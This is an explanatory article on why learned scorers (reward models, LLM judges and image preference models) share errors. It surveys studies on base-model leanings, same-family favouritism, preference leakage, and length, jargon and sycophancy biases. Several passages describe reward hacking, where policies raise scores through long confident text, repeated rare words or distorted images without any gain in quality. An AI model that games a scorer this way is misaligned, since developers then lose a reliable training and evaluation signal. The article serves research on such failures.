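# Shared errors among learned preference models: when agreement between scorers does not show quality

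## Learned scorers and the two reasons they agree

In machine learning, a scorer is a model that rates or compares the outputs of another model. Developers use scorers to train AI systems, pick the best of several answers and rank systems against each other, because using people for this is slow and expensive. A reward model learns from comparisons between text outputs to give each output a single number, and an image preference model does the same for pictures. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares outputs according to a written prompt. Developers often run several scorers on the same output and take agreement as a sign that the scores are right. Scorers often agree because they are right, but scorers with similar training can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

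Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on the same human judgements of helpfulness. Their paper, *Helping or Herding?*, shows two real chatbot replies that illustrate the difference between individual and shared errors. One was off-topic, but a single reward model scored it well. Combining the scores of several models reduced the error. The other was long-winded and did not respond to what the user had said. Every reward model rated it above average although its true reward was low, so combining their scores could not correct the error.

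### How a scorer is made

A reward model starts from comparisons. People read a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into numbers. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

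Equal strengths give even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way to fit such a model. Developers start with a base model, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and add a small linear layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number. They then train the network on the comparisons to reduce the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. They normally make only one pass over the comparisons because more passes risk overfitting. The set of comparisons is small compared with the text used to train the base model. The helpfulness data in Eisenstein and colleagues' study held 44,000 examples, and only half of them were used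 to train the reward models. Two reward models can therefore have a great deal in common before either is trained on any preferences.

Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so two reward models can give the same reply 3 and 5 points and still agree on every comparison. This causes problems in an ensemble, which merges the outputs of several scorers into one score. The median or minimum of the scores means little if the scorers use different zero points. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this with a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

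An LLM judge needs no training comparisons of its own. The developer writes instructions, pastes in one or two outputs and asks for a grade or a verdict. A well-known prompt that Lambert reproduces instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let length influence the decision. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) group reward models and LLM judges as "preference models". Their results give this grouping some support, because both kinds preferred vague answers more often than people did, even though they are built differently.

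Image preference models are trained in the same way as reward models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this method for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. In that version, the label on a comparison can be a fraction, such as the share of raters who chose one output over the other. Minimising the loss then brings the scorer's predicted win rates as close as possible to the human ones. If something irrelevant sways most raters, the scorer learns that bias too.

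The kinds of scorer are hard to separate in practice, because developers also use LLM judges to label the comparisons from which reward models learn. They do this mostly because it is cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of an LLM comparison at less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and that AI-made preference data has low noise and high bias. More data tends to cancel out the noise but not the bias, and every reward model trained on the same judge's labels can inherit that bias.

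### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a learned scorer is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from a model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the model, which the literature calls the policy, unchanged but shifts the distribution of its outputs. Researchers measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64, so quadrupling the number of draws moves the outputs only moderately further from the model's original distribution.

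Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's weights, making high-scoring outputs more likely. Left alone, this process can drive a policy into repetitive or nonsensical text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a KL penalty. The quantity they maximise is

average score − λ × KL(policy, starting policy),

where λ sets the price of moving away from the starting policy. The penalty bites hardest when the policy puts a lot of probability on text that the starting policy would almost never have produced. Lambert describes it as standard in most implementations as of 2026. It has a limit, which Eisenstein and colleagues point out: the penalty keeps the policy close to home without correcting any error in the reward model, and a developer wants the policy to move wherever the improvement is real.

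Scorers also filter training data. In rejection sampling, a developer draws perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keeps those that a reward model ranks highest and trains the policy to imitate them. LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations* used a related method to compare reward models. Each reward model chose among 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and a separate copy of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then learned from each set of choices. People compared the resulting models blind and cast 12,190 votes. Such votes serve as an anchor, which is evidence about quality from outside the scorers.

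Many leaderboards have no such anchor and rank models by LLM judges' grades. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) call grading by LLM judges the dominant way to evaluate language models.

These uses all select for high scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the scorer is wrong in its favour. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the scorer's errors, without raising the quality that the score is supposed to measure. Lambert's examples are long, confident-sounding responses that are no more helpful than short ones, and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise a reward model's score. Unlike an overfitted model, which does worse on new examples of the task it trained on, a policy that hacks its reward keeps scoring well on new prompts, because it has become better at getting high scores. The problem is that the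 scorer learned from a fixed set of comparisons, while optimisation keeps producing outputs unlike any in that set.

### Three parts of a score

Whether an ensemble protects against reward hacking depends on whether its members make different errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise. They write a score as the sum of the response's quality, an offset that depends only on the prompt and the scorer, and an error that depends on the response. The offset drops out when the responses being compared answer the same prompt. In the simplest version of their model, the remaining error splits into a part that all the scorers have in common and a part that belongs to one scorer alone. For a single prompt this leaves

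s = q + c + u.

Here q is the target quality, c is the shared error and u is the scorer's own error. For any output, q and c are the same for every scorer, while u differs between scorers. The long-winded chatbot reply had a low q and a high c. The off-topic reply also had a low q, but the error came from one reward model's u.

Suppose that the three parts vary independently from output to output. Their variances then add up to the variance of the score, and two scorers move together to the extent that q and c vary:

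correlation between two scorers = (var q + var c) / (var q + var c + var u).

The correlation between one scorer and the target quality is √[var q / (var q + var c + var u)]. We can compare two hypothetical cases with the same total variance.

| | var q | var c | var u | Correlation between two scorers | Correlation of each with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly quality | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
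| Mostly shared error | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Agreement is the same in both worlds, but quality accounts for half of the variation in scores in the top row and only a fifth in the bottom row. Adding more scorers of the same kind or scoring more outputs does not help to tell the worlds apart, because the scores have exactly the same statistical properties in both if all three parts follow normal distributions. Afrin and Shihab prove a more general version of this. If a quantity varies between responses and averages zero, adding it to the quality and subtracting it from every scorer's error leaves the scores unchanged. Without an anchor or some further assumption, it is therefore impossible to tell from the scores how much of the agreement is shared error.

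A correlation of 0.70 is realistic. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.72 on individual responses between three LLM judges from different companies, which graded responses to 100 writing tasks. Some of that agreement came from the grading scheme. When each judge wrote its own rubric (a list of criteria), the correlation fell to about 0.24, and giving the judges only the same headings restored a good part of the agreement. A shared rubric can direct every judge to what matters or to the same irrelevant feature, so it can contribute to q or c.

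The boundary between q and c also depends on what the developer wants to measure. A preference for tidy lists is an error if the target is factual correctness, but some of that preference counts as quality if the target is what readers prefer. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, the reward models' preference for lists was fairly close to that of human raters.

### Two conclusions people draw from agreement

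One conclusion people draw from agreement is that an output is good because many scorers rate it highly. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, applies this reasoning to whole models. Its four LLM judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with a concordance of 0.984 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The paper takes this to suggest that the judges were responding to "genuine quality differences". That is plausible, because models often differ a lot in ability and a ranking pools many answers. But a shared taste in legal prose could produce the same concordance, so the figure alone is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

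Agreement on a single output is even weaker evidence. Song and colleagues describe a pitch deck for a company offering for-profit school tutoring in China, which had banned such businesses in 2021. Two judges gave the deck 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10 and praised its professional tone and formatting. When a procedure made the judges recall relevant facts before grading, the 9.3 dropped to 6.5 and the 9.9 did not change.

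In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked three law students and three LLM judges to rate how thoroughly a model had analysed cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement was 0.41 among the judges but only 0.09 among the students, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each judge's ratings correlated weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges follow a pattern of their own rather than human judgement. The data are too thin to support that conclusion firmly, because there were only 22 cases and the students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, which lowers their measured agreement and leaves little variation for the judges' ratings to correlate with. The students and judges did rank the three prompting methods in the same order.

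The other conclusion is that a scorer is good because it agrees with the others, which is attractive because it saves the cost of human labels. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compares each judge with the mean score that the other judges gave the same answer, so the analysis doesn't need a human label for every item. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) suggests choosing judges that agree closely with one another as one way to make a training signal less noisy, although it also calls human adjudication essential when judges disagree. The advice makes sense for reducing noise, since scorers with small individual errors do agree more, but so do scorers with a large shared error.

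A developer who keeps the scorers that agree most can discard the best one. Suppose the error-heavy world has a third scorer without the shared error, whose score is q + u, where q has variance 0.4 and u has variance 0.6. It correlates with quality at 0.63, compared with 0.45 for each of the other two. But it correlates with each of them at only 0.28, while they correlate with each other at 0.70.

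Checking that a judge agrees with itself does not solve this either. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found two, both in commercial use, that scored above 0.95 for consistency on repeated runs but had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) argues that using several judges and reporting their agreement addresses the variation between them but not the biases they share. In that study, LLM judges' ratings of how verbose a response was correlated with its raw length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. A person added to a panel of these judges would therefore probably have looked like its least reliable member.

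## Errors that text scorers take from base models and preference data

Reward models from different developers often start from the same base model and learn from the same comparisons. Those comparisons may come from people with similar habits, and sometimes they come from an LLM judge. Any of these factors can give several scorers the same error before a developer combines them. Released reward models usually differ in several factors at once, which makes the source of a shared error hard to identify, so the most useful experiments change one factor and keep the rest fixed.

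### Leanings that come with the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, isolated the effect of the base model. They used exhaustive token search, which gives a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's fixed vocabulary as the answer. This produces a complete ranking of one-token answers that does not depend on what a policy happens to write.

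The group first ran this search in 2025 on ten leading reward models from RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Six started from Meta's Llama and four from Google's Gemma, both families of open models. The choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked the tokens. One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

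To test whether this difference was systematic, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They took the candidate answers from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value in text. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

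For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. A family that scored certain words highly regardless of the question would not show this reversal. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations, and were a matter of degree. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

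A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less clear results. The Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as answers to the question about the best thing and lower as answers to the one about the worst thing. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the differences between the families were in the same direction for both questions, so they are harder to interpret as differences in values.

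The base models already had this leaning. Christian and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns from the dictionary as answers to the same questions. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability a language model assigns to a piece of text. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. This held for both the instruction-following versions and the purely pretrained ones, which had seen no preference data.

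They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ has a known optimum, in which the new policy's probability for an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to the starting policy's probability times exp(r(x, y)/λ). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log[π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x)] + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

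Any two language models therefore define a reward, namely the one that would turn the first into the second. The raw ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities p and q:

½(p + q)(log q − log p).

They applied this to the greatest-thing question, with Gemma 2 2B as the starting model and Llama 3.2 3B as the end model. "Freedom" came first among 85,517 tokens and "Love" second from last, ahead only of a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size.

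The ten released reward models also differ in training data and method, so this evidence does not prove that the base model causes the difference between them. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical comparisons and settings. They trained one pair on Skywork v0.2, a collection of about 77,000 comparisons. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed early on, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without ever closing.

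Other pairs were trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection. The choice of collection made little difference, but the number of comparisons mattered. It took roughly 100,000 to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based models close together. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on about 22,000.

Two further results suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a safe threshold. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen models leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap. A released pair of reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. It may also preserve the base model's leanings, but nobody has tested that separately.

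A preference for "love" or "freedom" can count as an error even though neither is the correct answer, because the difference between the retrained models cannot come from the raters. The models learned from identical comparisons. Those comparisons probably contain little information about questions like this one, so the scores follow the base model's leanings. It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary, longer answers. Christian and colleagues point out that their earlier search found similar patterns in optimised answers of several tokens, but those are still much shorter than a full reply.

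A shared base model thus makes scorers agree within a family and disagree between families. In a panel of Llama-based reward models, the leaning towards agency words is part of the shared error. If half the panel is Gemma-based, much of that leaning shows up as disagreement, so whether an error is shared depends on the panel. Eisenstein and colleagues' results fit this, since their ensembles did better when the members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

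### Higher scores for text from the same family

Base models also affect how scorers treat full-length answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) examined answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Different reward models' scales are not comparable, so the analysis ranked the eight answers to each prompt and compared the average ranks. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect remained when the analysis separated reward models by training data.

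*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models' scores correlate with how much more probable a text is under one language model than under others. Across ten language models and five reward models, the correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, or roughly 1% of the variance in reward ranks. But every reward model had some correlations between 0.2 and 0.4, or roughly 4–16% of the variance.

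An LLM judge can show a similar preference, but it is easy to measure badly. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from judges in four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), with no model judging its own answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measured answer quality. Qwen looked strongly biased by this comparison, at 16 percentage points, and Yi not at all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest.

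Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. Each family's answers got more support from the judge of that family than from the other three. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. On the items where the two human annotators agreed, accounting for their verdict did not reduce the same-family effect, so quality differences that people could see did not explain it.

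Familiarity may explain much of the same-family effect. Judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token that they gave text from other families. Adjusting for this difference shrank the effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish that familiarity is the cause. The result does fit with the way reward models inherit the log-probabilities of their base models.

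This design had only one judge per family, so it cannot show directly that two judges from the same family share the preference. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) offers some evidence by comparing how accurate judges were under different test conditions. Two OpenAI models resembled each other more than judges from different companies did on average, and so did two Anthropic models. This held on every benchmark with data, but how closely they matched varied a lot between benchmarks, and two pairs of models are a small sample.

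Some studies find no favouritism by judges toward their own model family. *MemeCULT-1K* (2026), a benchmark of South Asian meme understanding, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge models that included other Gemini models. Its ranking of nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.92, and human raters also gave the Gemini models high scores. A second judge, from the Qwen family, scored a Qwen model at 3.27 out of 5, below the human score of 3.80. However, the Qwen judge gave low scores across the board, so it could still have favoured its own family relative to the others. Even so, family effects of a few points will not change a ranking in which the models are far apart.

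### Errors from common preference data

Preference data can produce common strengths and weaknesses in scorers with different base models. *RewardBench 2* shows this in its appendices, which report results for reward models trained from several base models on each of two collections. The Tulu mix has 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, and Skywork has about 80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets. Each test question had one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives the range of accuracy across five base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

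| Training comparisons | Spotting factual errors | Spotting answers to a different question | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 69–75% | 71–76% | 62–65% |
| Skywork | 60–63% | 83–94% | 58–72% |

In the first two columns, every Skywork-trained model was worse than every Tulu-trained one at spotting factual errors and better at noticing that an answer had missed the question. The base model mattered more in maths, where the 72% came from a Qwen-based reward model. Four of the five base models descend from Llama, so they are less varied than their number suggests, but the Qwen-based models followed the same pattern in the first two columns. Models with similar accuracy may also have failed on different questions.

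Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features of answers and tried to trace the scorers' errors back to the training data. The features were length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so the researchers built counterfactual pairs, in which two answers differ mainly in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, for instance by making it longer, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so that any change in style caused by rewriting itself would be in both.

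Each feature had 100 questions. Most came from real chatbot users, but the sycophancy questions had to express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were about language research. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged four of the features, and three of the paper's authors judged vagueness because it required expertise.

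The study measures skew, the share of pairs in which a scorer prefers the answer with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the scorer and the human majority choose differently. People may prefer the feature too, so a skew above 50% is not in itself an error, and the study uses the human skew as the reference.

The researchers tested four reward models, two based on Gemma and two on Llama, and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was highest for vagueness and jargon, at more than half of the pairs. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people did so in 33.7%. They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people.

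Lists were the exception, with miscalibration of only around 15%. The reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people preferred lists about as often.

Sycophancy shows why it is necessary to measure both how often scorers prefer the agreeable answer and whether they match people's choices on each pair. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate. Yet the reward models disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs, which is not far from the 50% expected if their choices were unrelated. The LLM judges chose the agreeable answer much more often than people did, in about 75–85% of pairs.

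To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, on which all four reward models had trained. When only one of the two answers had a list, raters had picked that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had picked it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then correlated the amount of each feature with the choices that people and reward models made on the counterfactual pairs. The correlation averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, which means that, on average, the reward models favoured these features while people slightly disliked them.

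Part of this amplification may arise because the two texts in a counterfactual pair differ in little besides the feature being tested. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 65.5% corresponds to a lead of log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. Differences in content often outweigh such a small lead in ordinary comparisons, but in a counterfactual pair it can decide nearly every case, so a moderate imbalance in the data can become a skew of almost 90%. The same would happen in best-of-n sampling when the candidates are about equally good.

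This does not explain the results for jargon. A win rate of 54.4% slightly favours jargon, but the reward models chose the jargon-heavy answer slightly less than half the time. People disliked jargon far more in the counterfactual pairs than the training comparisons would imply. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. Another possibility is that answers with jargon in the training data tended to be better for other reasons, such as being more expert. A reward model could then learn to reward the jargon itself, even if no rater liked it.

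The study gives good evidence that these reward models share errors, but weaker evidence that Skywork caused them. It included no reward model trained on different data for comparison, and Christian and colleagues report that two of the four were trained on a much larger mixture before Skywork. The LLM judges, which did not get their preferences from this training procedure, also favoured vague answers. Retraining the reward models on counterfactual examples reduced several of the errors, which is some causal evidence, but it shows only that data can change a bias, not where the bias came from. The human reference is also rough, with 100 pairs per feature and three votes on each pair.

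Training data that corrects one common error can create another. Fein and colleagues tested how often five reward models scored a correct answer to a school maths problem above an incorrect one. They then made the correct answer more than twice as long without changing its result. An older model, based on the DeBERTa network, rose from 49.5% to 83.7%, which shows a strong preference for length. The four newer models fell from 75–85% to 56–71%. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

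The four newer models came from two developers and were built on both Llama and Qwen base models, so mixing developers or base models would not have protected an ensemble from this error. An ensemble could have included the old DeBERTa model, which erred in the opposite direction, but that model was no better than chance on the original answers. The result concerns maths, where the extra words added nothing, so it does not contradict the finding that earlier Skywork models preferred longer answers to everyday questions.

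### Habits of human raters

If people everywhere make the same mistake when comparing answers, separately collected datasets will contain it. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The best example is the preference for lists, which appears in the Skywork comparisons, in the crowd workers' votes collected by Bharadwaj and colleagues, and in all four reward models on average. This preference is an error only if the scorers are meant to measure something other than what readers prefer.

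A bias toward confident wording may be another inherited error. Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers. All five reward models then preferred the correct answer to a wrong one less often, with drops of between 9 and 31 percentage points and an average of 22.6. On maths questions where both answers were wrong, three reward models from one Skywork pipeline preferred the hedged answer in less than 4% of cases, although it would be the better one because it signals doubt.

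This error occurred with Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa base models and with data from different developers. A general human preference for confident answers would explain this pattern, but Fein and colleagues did not ask people to compare the same answers. The scorers' preference could also come from pretraining or from LLM judges that labelled some of the data. An exception was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions.

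The same five models tended to favor answers suggested by the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models then favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. All five had this weakness, but the range is wide enough that much of the error on any one question may still be specific to the individual model.

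The evidence on stereotypes is also mixed. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models for social bias and analysed in depth five strong ones built on three families of base model. These five tended to prefer sentences that went against stereotypes of race and religion, but sentences that matched stereotypes of gender and profession. One explanation is that raters and developers are more alert to racial and religious stereotypes, although the study did not test this. On a second test, which changed only the gendered words in a sentence, the direction of the bias differed between reward models.

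Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that all five reward models scored near chance when picking the more pleasant of two situations, with accuracies from 42% to 59% on the standard questions. This failure came from the test, because the prompt had not asked for a pleasant situation. When the prompt did ask for one, accuracy rose to between 69% and 79% for all five. A failure shared by several scorers may therefore come from the prompt.

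### Labels and answers written by other models

Language models now write many of the answers that other models learn from, and they label many of the preference comparisons. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between models may therefore reflect "inherited decision structure rather than independent reasoning". Developers seldom disclose enough about their training data for an outsider to check whether it does.

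Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested what happens when an LLM judge is related to the model that wrote a policy's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model, a "student", on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two standard benchmarks.

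Their leakage score measures how far a judge favours its own student. Take the student's win rate under its own teacher and under the other judge, and let A be the average of the two. The score is

(win rate under own teacher − A) / A,

averaged over the two students in the comparison. If a student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge, that gives 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B. Li and colleagues interpret the near-zero score as an absence of leakage for that pair. But the score only measures differences between judges. If GPT-4o and Llama both favoured the same student for the same bad reason, their win rates would match and the score would still be zero.

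The main experiment had no human labels, so a high score shows that judges disagree but not which of them is wrong. A smaller test gives better evidence of a real error because it used comparisons that people had already judged. In each comparison, GPT-4 was the judge, and one answer came from a model that had learned from GPT-4's outputs or a similar source. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 percentage points.

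Li and colleagues found, using the GPT-4o and Gemini students, that the effect was weaker when the judge was more distantly related to the data.

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The data came from a model that had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| A different model in the same series | 8.9% |
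| An older series from the same company | 2.8% |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone assembling a panel of judges, because a judge's preferences passed almost unchanged through an intermediate model, which need not share the judge's name or developer. If several judges are related in this way to the source of a policy's training data, they can all overrate the policy.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges did about as well as guessing at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student 82.4% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. For Llama and Gemini, either change reduced the leakage less, from 18.8% to about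 14.5%.

These students learned to imitate whole answers, whereas a reward model learns from labels on comparisons. In an experiment closer to that setting, Li and colleagues first trained the students on text written by people, then used the large models only to label which of two responses was better. The students learned from those labels through direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The leakage score dropped to 5.2%. Labels may therefore pass on less of a judge's preferences than full answers do, at least to a policy. None of these studies trained several reward models on one judge's labels and measured the error they shared with the judge.

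The Tulu comparisons come closest to such a test, since GPT-4o labelled them. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models trained on these comparisons ranked answers from Tulu models higher than Skywork-trained reward models did. It gives two reasons: one Tulu model had written some of the answers in the comparisons, and another had been trained on the comparisons. The analysis did not test whether GPT-4o's labelling preferences also contributed. A bias shared by reward models may therefore come from the answers in their training comparisons, even when one model provided all the labels.

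Newer evidence suggests that leakage is not inevitable. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) examined a dental hygiene coach, for which two small student models trained on examples generated by Claude. If this biased Claude as a judge, its scores should have risen relative to a GPT judge's as the students trained on more examples. No quality measure showed this rise for both students, and several moved the other way. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that leakage grew steadily with the share of a teacher's data in the training mix. The two designs are not quite comparable, because even in the smallest condition the dental students had seen 1,000 of Claude's examples. If they had already picked up most of Claude's style by then, more examples would have added little and the test would have missed the effect.

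## Flaws that image scorers share

Shared errors are easier to trace in image scorers than in text scorers because developers of image generators rely on a handful of public preference models, whose makers have published the sources of their human preference data. The figures below come from *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2; Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025). *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced MPS, which predicts several kinds of preference as well as an overall one.

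| Scorer | Base model | Human choices | Who chose | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 | annotators | DiffusionDB |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 | users of a web app | the same users |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 | annotators | DiffusionDB and photo captions |
| MPS | CLIP | 918,000 | annotators | users' prompts and generated ones |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL 7B | 1.17 million | annotators and Midjourney users | HPSv2's prompts, photo captions and Midjourney |

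CLIP and BLIP are models trained on captioned pictures to measure how well a text fits an image. Qwen2-VL is a larger language model that also takes images as input. DiffusionDB is a collection of prompts that people typed into the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Three of the scorers start from CLIP, and three use prompts from DiffusionDB. Wu and colleagues found the name of the art website ArtStation in 28.5% of DiffusionDB's prompts and had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts to remove such style words. The older collections consist mostly of images from Stable Diffusion and related models. On the test set that Ma and colleagues built from newer images, the four older scorers matched the human choice in 59–66% of pairs, and HPSv3 matched it in 77%.

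### Images with broken structure

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with four different rewards. The first was HPSv2. The second was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture. The third, ORM, was a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO.

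Each reward distorted the images differently. HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and its images showed the requested objects less reliably. The detector and ORM produced plain scenes built around a single object, which scored lower on aesthetics. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images still looked oversaturated. Most of these distortions led to lower scores from another kind of scorer.

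However, broken structure appeared under all four rewards. The generator produced bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether scorers detect such artefacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but human judges found artefacts in only one. A scorer received one point for rating the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

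| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy, with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

UnifiedReward is a fine-tuned vision-language model, LAION-Aesthetics is a small network on top of CLIP, and DeQA and MANIQA measure general image quality.

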